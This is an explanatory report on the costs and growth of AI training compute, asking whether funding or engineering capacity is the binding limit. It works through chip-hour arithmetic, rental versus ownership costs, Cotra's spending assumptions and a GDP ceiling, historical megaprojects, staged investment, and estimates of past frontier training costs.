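# Will money or engineering limit the growth of AI training compute?

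## How money and engineering determine training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The notation 3.5e26 FLOP means 3.5 times 10 to the 26th power. Training is done on specialised chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, and the largest runs use many thousands of them for months. A cluster is a set of chips networked to work on one job.

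Forecasters care about training compute because it has been a main input to AI progress and is much easier to measure than data or ideas. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects figures on AI trends, gave some reasons for focusing on compute in a 2022 summary of a forecast by researcher Ajeya Cotra. Many successful algorithms were decades old and only became competitive once researchers had enough compute to run them. Models also improve in a fairly regular way as developers use more compute. By Epoch's figures at the time, training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms had become 44 times more efficient since 2012.

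Algorithms still matter, so forecasters also use the term effective compute, which means training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* cites a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. At that rate, a training run of constant size would have twice the effective compute after 16 months, with no extra spending. So if training compute stopped growing, AI progress would probably slow but wouldn't stop.

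### Two ways to count the same operations

The physical way to work out training compute is to multiply four quantities:

**Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time**

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could do if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Chips never reach this speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that training achieves. Running time is the time during which the job makes progress, so it excludes hours lost to breakdowns.

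Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second, gets 40% utilisation, and trains for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Then:

100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5e26 FLOP

The peak speed is an assumed round number, about right for Nvidia's H100, which went into mass use in 2023. The 40% is also an assumption, though a reasonable one. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, note that Meta reached 41% when it trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s. Benchmark runs of the same model on about 2,300 chips reached 54%, so small tests can overstate the percentage a large cluster will reach.

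The financial way has only two terms:

**Training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar**

These two identities describe the same run. Dividing the budget by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, and multiplying chip-hours by the speed each chip actually achieves gives FLOP. At $2.74 per chip-hour (a real price, explained below), the example gets about 5.3e17 FLOP per dollar. If engineers raise utilisation by a tenth, each dollar buys a tenth more compute, so money and engineering are not entirely separate limits.

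Rising rental prices can also reduce FLOP per dollar. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, put the H100 rate on one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. A fixed rental budget therefore bought 28% less compute on the same chips after five months.

### What the example run costs

The run uses 240 million chip-hours (100,000 chips for 2,400 hours), and its cost depends on which rental price is used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for mid-October 2026, $2.74 in an index of completed rentals and a provisional median of $3.53 in advertised rates. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 price of $2.95 for late November but does not name the index. The price from completed rentals seems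 the best basis here because it reflects what customers paid. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $660 million.

A developer that owns its chips doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin. Patel and Nishball use $1.42 per chip-hour for an owner's full cost of equipment and operations, which brings the same run down to about $340 million, roughly half the rental cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average as its own estimates based on hardware and energy.

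All of these are versions of amortised cost, which charges a run only for the time it used the chips. Upfront cost is the full price of buying everything the run needs. Patel and Nishball estimate that a server with eight H100s costs $250,000, including its share of networking and storage, so 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else, such as land, construction and electrical equipment. At the same ratio, everything other than computing hardware would add about $1.5 billion in the example, for a total of about $4.6 billion.

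| Price basis | Per chip-hour | Cost of the run | Upfront cost is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's cost (Patel and Nishball) | $1.42 | $340 million | 13 times |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $560 million | 8 times |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $660 million | 7 times |
| Advertised rates, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $850 million | 5 times |

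Estimates of upfront cost are rough. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and one of $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

Why roughly tenfold? Mostly because the run uses up a small part of what the developer bought. After 100 days the chips are still there and can do years of other work. Cottier and colleagues turn this into a formula:

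**Amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.32**

The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value as better ones appear. It comes from their estimate that the computing performance a dollar buys improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 0.32). In the example, 240 million chip-hours are about 27,400 chip-years. At $31,250 per chip, the hardware loses about $276 million in value, or 9% of its purchase price. Electricity for the chips themselves adds only about $14 million, at 700 watts per chip and a typical US industrial price of 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

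The ratio of upfront to amortised cost depends on the length of the training run, and a run of 200 days would halve it. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Cottier and colleagues estimate an upfront cost of $800 million and an amortised cost of $40 million, a ratio of twenty. The ratio also depends on how long the hardware stays useful. In Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt data centre, the annual cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

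Recent prices make that assumption harder to choose. Accountants usually depreciate a GPU evenly over six years, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which H100 rents rose 35% from January 2026. The firm invests in technology companies, so its optimism warrants some caution, though the rental indices above also rose. While rents stay high, an owner who trains a model gives up the rent the chips could have earned, so the $660 million is the better measure of the run's cost.

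### Willingness to spend, ability to spend, and what the money covers

Willingness to spend is the most any actor would choose to pay for a single training run's compute, while ability to spend is the most it could raise. A rich company may be able to raise $10 billion but not believe any model is worth that much. A start-up may be convinced that a model is worth $10 billion but find no one to lend it the money.

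Renting makes a training run easier to fund, because the developer doesn't need $4.6 billion up front. But it helps less than the price of the run suggests, because owners of scarce chips can refuse to rent them for just 100 days. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes rental periods of several years as common. Even a one-year contract for 100,000 chips at $2.35 per chip per hour commits the developer to about $2.1 billion. Someone also has to buy the chips first, and many smaller operators pay double-digit interest rates.

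The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large data centres. They have had far more room to spend, but they face limits too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview includes a June 2026 projection that five hyperscalers' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would need to draw on savings, borrow or issue new shares to keep building at the same pace.

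The final run is also only part of what a model costs. Developers try out designs at smaller scale, abandon some runs, and test and adjust the finished model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run. For the example, this means 4e26 to 1.4e27 FLOP, or roughly $800 million to $2.6 billion at October's rental price. The range is wide because the evidence comes from a handful of older projects.

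Researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of the total cost, counting equity as pay, in the four projects that Cottier and colleagues examined, all from 2023 or earlier. That share has probably shrunk. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) write in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* that many model developers now spend about ten times as much on GPUs as on employees. Their figure covers whole companies rather than single projects, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but salaries are unlikely to still make up a third of a frontier project's cost.

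AI companies also need chips to serve users. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the 2026 shortage to demand for running finished models, especially for writing code and generating images and video. A developer with a million chips might therefore train on a small fraction of them. Treating a company's total spending as its training budget would overstate its largest training run, possibly by a lot.

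### Three layers of engineering effort

Software and operations for the training job are the work closest to the model, and they raise utilisation and reduce lost running time. Patel and Nishball report that, in benchmarks on the same 128 H100s training a model the size of GPT-3, Nvidia's software improvements alone raised utilisation from 34% to 54% during 2024. That is a large gain for one year, although a test on 128 chips leaves out most of the problems of running 100,000. Operations matter about as much. In an illustrative calculator from SemiAnalysis, a cluster interrupted every 4.8 hours loses about 14% of its useful work, and one interrupted every 2.9 hours loses 28%. If the example's 100 days were calendar days, those losses would cut the run to 3.0e26 or 2.5e26 FLOP.

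Data-centre and power construction determines how many chips can run and how many can work together. It requires land, permits, grid connections, cooling and many electricians. Lead time, the time from the decision to build capacity to its use, matters most for a forecast. Quartz (2026) cites an Epoch projection that xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis would reach one gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest of five such projects due in 2026.

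Expanding chip supply is the work furthest removed from the developer. It includes building factories for processors and memory, and designing faster chips. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis found several simultaneous shortages, including in high-speed memory and on the most advanced production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Faster chips increase FLOP per dollar only if speed grows by a larger factor than cost. According to Patel and Nishball, Nvidia's GB200 system costs about 1.6 times as much per chip to own and run as the H100, so each chip has to train more than about 1.6 times as fast to deliver more FLOP per dollar.

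### Finding the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input that would raise training compute most if its limit were relaxed. The first identity alone isn't enough to find it, because the four terms multiply, and 10% more of any of them gives 10% more compute. The terms differ in how much each can increase, and how soon.

Suppose the developer from the example had a spare $5 billion but had to finish its next model within six months. The money would pay for a second cluster of the same size, which would double the compute for the run if the two clusters could work as one. But in April 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Building a cluster would take longer still, if even the fastest gigawatt site needs a year. The $5 billion may therefore buy almost no extra compute within six months.

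If the developer's engineers improved the software enough to raise utilisation from 40% to 54%, the same 100 days would yield 4.7e26 FLOP. Matching that gain with hardware would take 35,000 extra chips, which would cost $1.1 billion, excluding buildings. Here utilisation is the bottleneck, and the developer has plenty of money. Utilisation can't stay the bottleneck forever, because it can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 40% can increase compute by at most a factor of 2.5. Training for longer would also add compute, but it would delay the model and tie up the chips for longer.

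If the developer has three years instead of six months, it has time to spend its $5 billion on chips and new buildings. Money may then become the bottleneck, or the supply of chips and power may still limit the developer. A start-up with $300 million and an offer of chips at October's price is limited by money from the first day, because it can afford less than half of the example run, however good its engineers are.

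A single developer can also outbid the others for existing chips. The industry as a whole can't do this, and while supply is fixed, extra spending mostly raises prices and moves chips between buyers. The largest training run could therefore keep growing for a while during a shortage, as long as one developer is willing to pay more than everyone else.

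## Models of how much anyone would spend on training

How much a developer would spend to outbid the others depends on how much it thinks the largest training run is worth. Forecasters have to model that value because they can't look it up. They usually start from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra asked in which year some developer could afford the compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

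For each year, the model compares the compute such a system would need with the compute somebody could buy. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, but still had to estimate how much anyone would spend on one training run.

Her spending numbers were a small part of a report of over 200 pages, and she called the report's quantitative estimates "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced it. But the model's result depends heavily on the spending numbers. Hadshar re-ran the model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, using forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The tournament's superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) gave answers implying that the cost of the most expensive run would double only every 8.4 years. With their inputs, the chance that someone could afford the necessary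 compute by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. The spending growth rate accounted for more of that drop than any other input.

### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Her first premise was that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025. According to passages Hadshar quotes, she started from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, which took about 1.3e23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. She guessed that companies had already done unpublished runs two to eight times as large. She thought it quite likely that someone would finish a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Reaching $1 billion required spending to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of a company like Google.

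The recent pace was less certain than it looked. It matched a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, but Epoch AI later found that analysis too aggressive, with some evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. In 2022, she also became slightly less confident in the $1 billion run after technology shares fell.

The second premise is her guess that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model by about 2040. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Large technology companies were worth around ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. She thought one of them could borrow 10–50% of its value for a sufficiently promising project, which would add $100–500 billion to its cash. She also expected these companies to grow as a share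 of the economy if AI kept improving.

The final run would get only part of that money, because she expected salaries, data and smaller experiments to bring the cost of a whole project to 2–10 times that of its final run. She settled on about $100 billion for the run, which implies a project of $200 billion to $1 trillion. A large company's cash and credit in 2019 came to about $150–600 billion, so a company could fund the upper part of that range only with the growth she predicted. Her figure of hundreds of billions was for the whole project, though some summaries of the forecast give it for a single run.

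Almost all of this evidence is about ability to spend. She assumed willingness by asking what a company would pay if it had already done a $1 billion training run and saw a chance of training a transformative model.

Getting from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.26 years. She rounded this to two years, which multiplies spending by 2^7.5 ≈ 181, so a training run in 2040 would cost about $180 billion instead of $100 billion.

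Cotra's forecast also appears with a doubling time of 2.5 years. This seems to be because the two-year rate covers only 2025 to 2040. She expected growth to slow after that and eventually match GDP growth, so a single doubling time for the whole path has to be longer than two years. Hadshar notes that the 2.5 years is labelled in the model as the rate in 2025, but that Cotra agreed it made sense to treat it as the rate from 2025 onwards. It can't hold until 2100, since thirty doublings would bring the cost of a training run to a billion billion dollars.

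Even the two-year version implies fairly slow growth by the standards of AI forecasts. If spending doubles every two years and prices halve every 2.5 years, compute grows by a factor of 2^0.5 × 2^0.4 ≈ 1.9 a year. Forecasts of several-fold annual growth require spending to grow, or chips to improve, much faster.

### The ceiling of 1% of GDP

Spending that doubles every two years would eventually exceed the size of the economy, so the model caps spending on a single run at 1% of the largest country's GDP, with that GDP assumed to grow by 3% a year.

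She reached the 1% by comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. Transformative AI would probably be worth more than either, so a country might devote 1% of GDP to it for five years. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final run, then:

**5 years × 1% of GDP ÷ 5 = 1% of one year's GDP**

The arithmetic works only because two separate guesses happen to cancel. With her full range of 2–10 for the ratio of project cost to the cost of the final run, the ceiling would be between 0.5% and 2.5% of GDP.

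US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows 3% a year, 1% of GDP would be about $240 billion in 2025 and $380 billion in 2040, in 2020 dollars. The table shows when different paths would reach the ceiling.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Largest run in 2040 | Reaches 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in 2025 | 2 years | $181 billion | About 2042 |
| $1 billion in 2025 | 2.26 years | $100 billion | About 2045 |
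| $1 billion in 2025 | 2.5 years | $64 billion | About 2047 |
| $35 million in 2024 (superforecasters) | 8.4 years | $0.13 billion | Not this century |

None of these paths reaches the ceiling before the 2040s, so a forecast of the next ten years depends far more on the starting figure and the growth rate than on the exact ceiling.

The ceiling also understates the money needed upfront, because her prices came from cloud rentals, at about $1 an hour for Nvidia's V100, and so give only the amortised cost of a run. In the earlier 100-day example, the upfront cost was about seven times the rental cost. At the same ratio, her $100 billion run would need about $700 billion of equipment, more than the cash and credit she counted. A run at the ceiling would need equipment worth 7% of a year's GDP, more than the 5% allotted to the whole project.

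The forecast could still come true, because a longer run would lower the ratio and the equipment could also do other work. But someone would have to buy all the equipment first, and the model doesn't specify who would.

### Government megaprojects and private booms

Cotra's hypothetical AI project would cost 1% of GDP a year for five years, or 5% in total, which is about three times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP and 1.4 times Apollo's. She put the Manhattan Project's total cost at 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo's at 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. If she had used these historical totals, again with a fifth going to the final run, the ceiling would have been 0.34% of GDP (about $130 billion in 2040) based on the Manhattan Project, or 0.72% (about $270 billion) based on Apollo. The Manhattan Project figure is below the $181 billion that the two-year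 doubling would give.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts peak annual spending at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for NASA during Apollo. Her Apollo total of 3.6% over four years averages 0.9% a year, which is higher than that peak and suggests that her total is slightly too high. Either way, the United States has never spent 1% of GDP a year on either kind of project, even in wartime, so her ceiling assumes a bigger effort than both precedents.

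Governments paid for both, and neither needed to earn a profit. Private investors have sometimes spent a larger share of national income. During Britain's railway boom, spending on construction reached about 7% of national income in 1847, by the usual estimates. Railway companies raised much of the money by selling shares for a small deposit and collecting the rest as they built. Many shareholders struggled to pay, and railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. The boom still left Britain with thousands of miles of working railway.

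The American telecoms boom of the late 1990s was smaller, with investment peaking at a little over 1% of GDP a year. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow faster than it did. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002. Much of the new fibre lay unused for years, until demand caught up and later owners, who had often bought it cheaply, put it to use.

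These booms show that investors will put several per cent of GDP into one technology without any guarantee of a return. They are weaker evidence of what anyone would spend on one training run, because many companies shared the spending and no single railway line or cable cost nearly that much. The AI industry could match the railway boom's spending without ever putting 1% of GDP into one model.

Railway track and fibre last for decades, whereas chips lose about a third of their value each year. After an AI crash, the buildings and power connections would stay useful, but the computing hardware, which made up about two-thirds of the original investment, would lose most of its value within a few years. Lenders who know this may be more cautious than the railway shareholders were.

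### What a national project could buy

Berg and Ho worked out how much compute an American government project could get if it spent like Apollo. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's AI chips, and have plenty of political support. Apollo's peak share of GDP corresponds to about $244 billion a year today. Three years of this, followed by a 100-day run, gives:

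**0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2e10 × 8,640,000 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP**

The 0.8 is the share of spending that goes to hardware. The bracket covers three years of purchases, with chips delivering 30% more speed per dollar each year. An H100 does 2.2e10 FLOP per second for each dollar of its price, and the running time (100 days) and utilisation (40%) match the earlier example. The final factor of 2 comes from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles a chip's speed.

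They also estimated the project's compute by extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American companies. This gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, which they convert to about 3e29 FLOP. That conversion looks high, because at 40% utilisation and 8-bit speed, 27 million H100s would do about 1.9e29 FLOP in 100 days. The headline result, 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, is close to the lower figure. It is about 500 times the largest run at the time of writing and about 10,000 times GPT-4.

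If the trend continues, American companies would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, nearly as much as a national project would spend at the Apollo program's peak share of GDP. Such a project would therefore hardly need to raise spending. Much of its advantage would come from using chips that different companies already own to train one model. By one estimate, pooling the chips would by itself give the largest project 4–5 times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year, while the full project would bring it forward by about two years.

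The calculation leaves out a lot, as they acknowledge. A rush of government orders would raise chip prices, and a war over Taiwan could cut off supply. Developers also normally do a series of intermediate runs to find problems before a much larger one, and more money can't easily shorten that process. The amortised cost of the run would also be much lower than the $732 billion spent over three years. At the rate of depreciation used earlier, a 100-day run on about $590 billion of chips uses up roughly $50 billion of their value, or less than 0.2% of GDP. A 100-day run on an Apollo-sized budget would therefore fall well short of the 1% ceiling.

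### Models in which spending responds to AI

In the 2020 forecast, spending doubles on a fixed schedule whether or not AI is profitable. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI capabilities might take off is more realistic. Spending on compute and research grows at a steady rate until AI can automate enough work for investors and governments to recognise its value, and then it grows faster. More compute then automates more work, which increases output and research. The model caps spending at set shares of the world economy. However, the user chooses the growth rates before and after the acceleration, so the model can't explain why investors would spend at those rates.

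*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, calculates how much investment in AI is worthwhile, taking into account adjustment costs, the extra expense of building capacity quickly. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with a framework for automation and a model of economic growth. In the model, compute and better algorithms allow AI to automate more tasks, automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI.

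Epoch AI reports that the model's optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, about 80% of a year's US GDP, though Epoch itself calls this prediction dubious. The figure covers all investment in AI, so it isn't directly comparable to a ceiling on spending for one training run, but even 1% of it would be $250 billion.

The $25 trillion optimum depends on AI eventually being able to do most human work. The gain would then be a large share of all future output, which is far more than $25 trillion. Actual investors might not spend that much, because the optimum is the best choice only under the model's assumptions. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion, less than a third of the optimum, for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

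### How uncertain returns change spending

Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten steps they thought necessary for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave 46% to one of these steps, a massive increase in the production of chips and power. They thought production would be easy if the AI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips), but that the investment would be nearly impossible to arrange if it needed about a billion, especially with uncertain returns.

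Such an investment might fail because no one involved can guarantee that the final customers will buy. A chip factory needs years of orders to pay for itself, so its owner wants customers to commit before construction starts. But a developer can't safely commit to years of purchases if its income depends on a model it hasn't trained yet, and its lenders face the same risk.

The argument is weaker than it first appears. The 46% is conditional on earlier steps, including AI that does an hour of human work for less than $25. Investors would then have much less reason to doubt demand, and the remaining difficulty would be building everything by 2043. Raising the 46% to 100% would also only increase the paper's final estimate from 0.4% to 0.9%. Finally, the paper is about producing enough chips to run AI across the whole economy, which could take far more hardware than training one model.

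Nobody has to commit the whole investment at the start. Epoch AI argues that investors would probably break a thousandfold increase into tenfold steps, deploy products after each one, and use the returns to decide whether to continue. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion, and overestimating the returns at that scale would be ruinous. Smaller steps also let engineers check how well an algorithm scales before they build more hardware for it.

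In a hypothetical example, a $1 trillion system would earn $3 trillion if AI keeps paying off at larger scales. Investors could build it immediately, or first build systems costing $10 billion and $100 billion. They give each of the three scales a 60% chance of paying off, provided the previous one did. The chance that all three pay off is 0.6³, or about 22%.

Building the largest system right away costs $1 trillion for an expected return of about $650 billion, an average loss of $350 billion. If the investors build in stages, they always spend $10 billion, have a 60% chance of spending another $100 billion, and have a 36% chance of spending the final trillion. Their expected cost is $10 billion + $60 billion + $360 billion = $430 billion. The expected return is the same, so they make about $220 billion on average, before any income from the smaller systems.

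With two years between stages and a 10% annual discount rate, waiting reduces the expected profit to about $140 billion, which is still better than a loss. But if investors were 95% sure of each stage, building immediately would be worth about $1.6 trillion and building in stages about $1.1 trillion, so they would skip the stages. The huge optimum in *GATE* makes more sense for investors that confident, but real investors seem to be much less so.

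Investors could take larger or quicker steps if they could judge returns before deployment. Epoch AI suggests that better benchmarks, or reliable laws relating compute to economic productivity, might let them do so. A company that fears losing to a rival may also take a step sooner than it otherwise would. Larger projects, however, have longer lead times, so investors wait longer for each result. Some purchases, such as a chip factory, also can't easily be divided, because a partly built factory produces nothing.

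Staged investment limits a developer's total stock of compute more directly than it limits one training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock was growing about 2.2 times a year, and thought that developers could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their stock. This can't last long, because if the largest run used 10% of a developer's compute, at these rates it would need 23% after one year, 52% after two, and more than the developer had after three.

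## Records of what frontier training has cost

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so almost every figure for past spending is an estimate. Researchers search the developer's papers and press reports for the type of chip, the number of chips and the length of the run. They use these to calculate the chip-hours, then multiply by a price per chip-hour. If the developer disclosed only the training compute, they estimate the chip-hours by dividing the compute by the speed each chip probably achieved.

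Cottier and colleagues estimated the training costs of 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive in their database when it came out. They collected 142 hardware prices, 52 for purchases and 90 for rentals. Their preferred estimate covers the final training run and adds the cost of energy to the amortised cost of hardware, calculated with the depreciation formula given earlier. On average, AI chips account for 44% of this total, the rest of the server for 29%, networking between servers for 17% and energy for 9%.

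The cost of Google's models was the hardest to estimate because Google has never sold TPUs, the chips it trains them on. The researchers estimated that a TPU costs about $2,200–2,650 to manufacture and that a comparable GPU would sell for roughly $10,000–12,000. They used the geometric mean of the two, about $5,000 per TPU.

### How wide the errors are

For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. GPT-4's final run is estimated at $40 million, so its interval is $12 million to $160 million. For models trained on TPUs, the interval is 0.2 to 5 times the estimate. Purchase costs are more certain, at 0.5 to 2 times for GPUs, because they don't depend on how long the run lasted.

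Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against reported costs for only two models. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research collaboration, a public grant and energy records imply that the final training run cost about $1.2 million. The amortised method gave $0.8 million and rental prices gave $2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's training log implies $1.98 million, while the amortised method gave $0.7 million and rental prices gave $1.5 million. The amortised method, which they preferred, was therefore too low both times, by about a third for BLOOM and about two-thirds for OPT-175B. Both models were also tiny by today's standards, so they are weak checks on an estimate for GPT-4.

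The growth rate is much more certain than any single cost, because an error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the rate. Amortised cost grew 2.4x a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Estimates based on rental prices and on purchase costs each gave 2.5x, and assuming faster or slower depreciation barely changed the result. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raised it to about 3x, so the growth rate depends more on which models are included than on how their costs are calculated.

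### What share goes to engineers

The same researchers also estimated staff pay for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They counted the contributors listed in each paper and guessed what share of full-time hours each had worked on the project (usually between 5% and 80%, with a median of 20%). They multiplied these shares by the length of the project and by typical pay, with a median of $330,000 a year including equity.

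The 29–49% share of total cost mentioned earlier falls to 19–33% without equity. The share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of listed contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the project's hardware cost rose from $4 million to $90 million. Gemini Ultra had the highest share, but its paper lists 941 contributors, and even a low estimate of the time each person spent may have been too high.

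This is the best available measure of engineering labour, but it leaves out operations staff, data-centre employees, and the people who build power connections or design chips. It also measures what developers paid, not how scarce the engineers were. A team could account for 10% of the cost and still be the bottleneck if nobody else could make the cluster work.

More recent figures from Anthropic support the earlier suggestion that this share has since fallen. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, an infographic based on Epoch AI's figures, gives Anthropic's total spending as $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for compute to serve users. The remaining $2.9 billion covered salaries, marketing and everything else. If all of it had paid for research staff, they would have made up 41% of development cost (2.9 ÷ 7.0), so their actual share must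 be lower, probably by a lot.

### Estimates since 2023

Later estimates of cost growth are higher. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found a rate equivalent to 2.8x a year for the largest models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 3.5x. The samples and starting dates differ, so these numbers don't prove that growth sped up.

The assumed growth rate makes a large difference to projected costs within a few years. If costs grew from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the largest training run would cost about $550 million by March 2026 at 2.4x a year, $900 million at 2.8x and $1.7 billion at 3.5x.

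Estimates for 2026 are closest to the slowest of these paths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the compute cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million and cites projections of $1–10 billion for the next generation. If the $500 million is based on rental prices, the comparable figure for GPT-4 is roughly $80 million, and costs have since grown only about 1.9x a year. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that it has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4.

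Training compute has grown faster than cost because chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP. That is around 25 times as much as GPT-4 and 1.4 times as much as the 100-day example run.

Training compute grew 4x a year over the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4. But Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026. If no larger run had taken place by then, growth since GPT-4 had averaged only 2.5x a year. At 5x a year, the record would have reached about 5.6e27 FLOP, eleven times the compute used for Grok 4. Either someone has done an undisclosed run of that size or growth has fallen behind the 5x trend.

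An undisclosed run of that size is possible. Under the earlier example's assumptions, it would take 1.6 million H100s for 100 days, but a developer that trained for 200 days in 8-bit arithmetic would need only about 400,000, and several developers have more chips than that.

Public evidence can't settle the matter because data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes. There seem to be no published compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which rank highest on the capability index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

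Newer models also don't always take more compute to train. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. According to Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute, yet did better on a range of benchmarks. They attribute much of the recent progress to further training after the initial run and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. Developers may not do the largest training run they can afford if they have better uses for their chips.

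### Training compute has outgrown chip supply

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grows 5x a year, the largest run's share of this new computing power doubles every year, which can't continue for long.

The gap is recent, since chip sales, measured in computing power, grew about sixfold in 2023, faster than training compute. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, though Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations.

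The gap is the same size in dollars. Computing performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023, so the 2.5x growth in sales corresponds to spending growth of 2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7x. For training runs, 3.5x growth in cost times 1.49 gives compute growth of 5.2x, close to the observed 5x. If the 3.5x figure is right, the cost of the largest runs has grown about twice as fast as the industry's spending on chips.

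A training run also uses chips from earlier years, so the world's total stock matters as well as its latest purchases. Epoch AI estimates that the stock roughly tripled in 2025. If it was one unit at the end of 2024, it rose to three units in 2025, an addition of two. If additions grow 2.5x a year, they come to five units in 2026 and the stock reaches eight, growing 2.7x. It then grows 2.6x in 2027. Stock growth gradually falls toward the growth rate of sales, and the gap with training compute widens.

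Something must have made up the difference. The physical identity from earlier can start from the world's chips:

**Training compute = world stock of computing power × developer's share × fraction of its chips on the run × utilisation × running time**

Recent growth rates for three of these terms are enough to account for the whole 5x:

| Term | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| World stock of AI computing power | 2.5–3x |
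| Leading developer's share of the stock | about 1.3x |
| Running time | 1.4x |
| All three multiplied | 4.7–5.6x |

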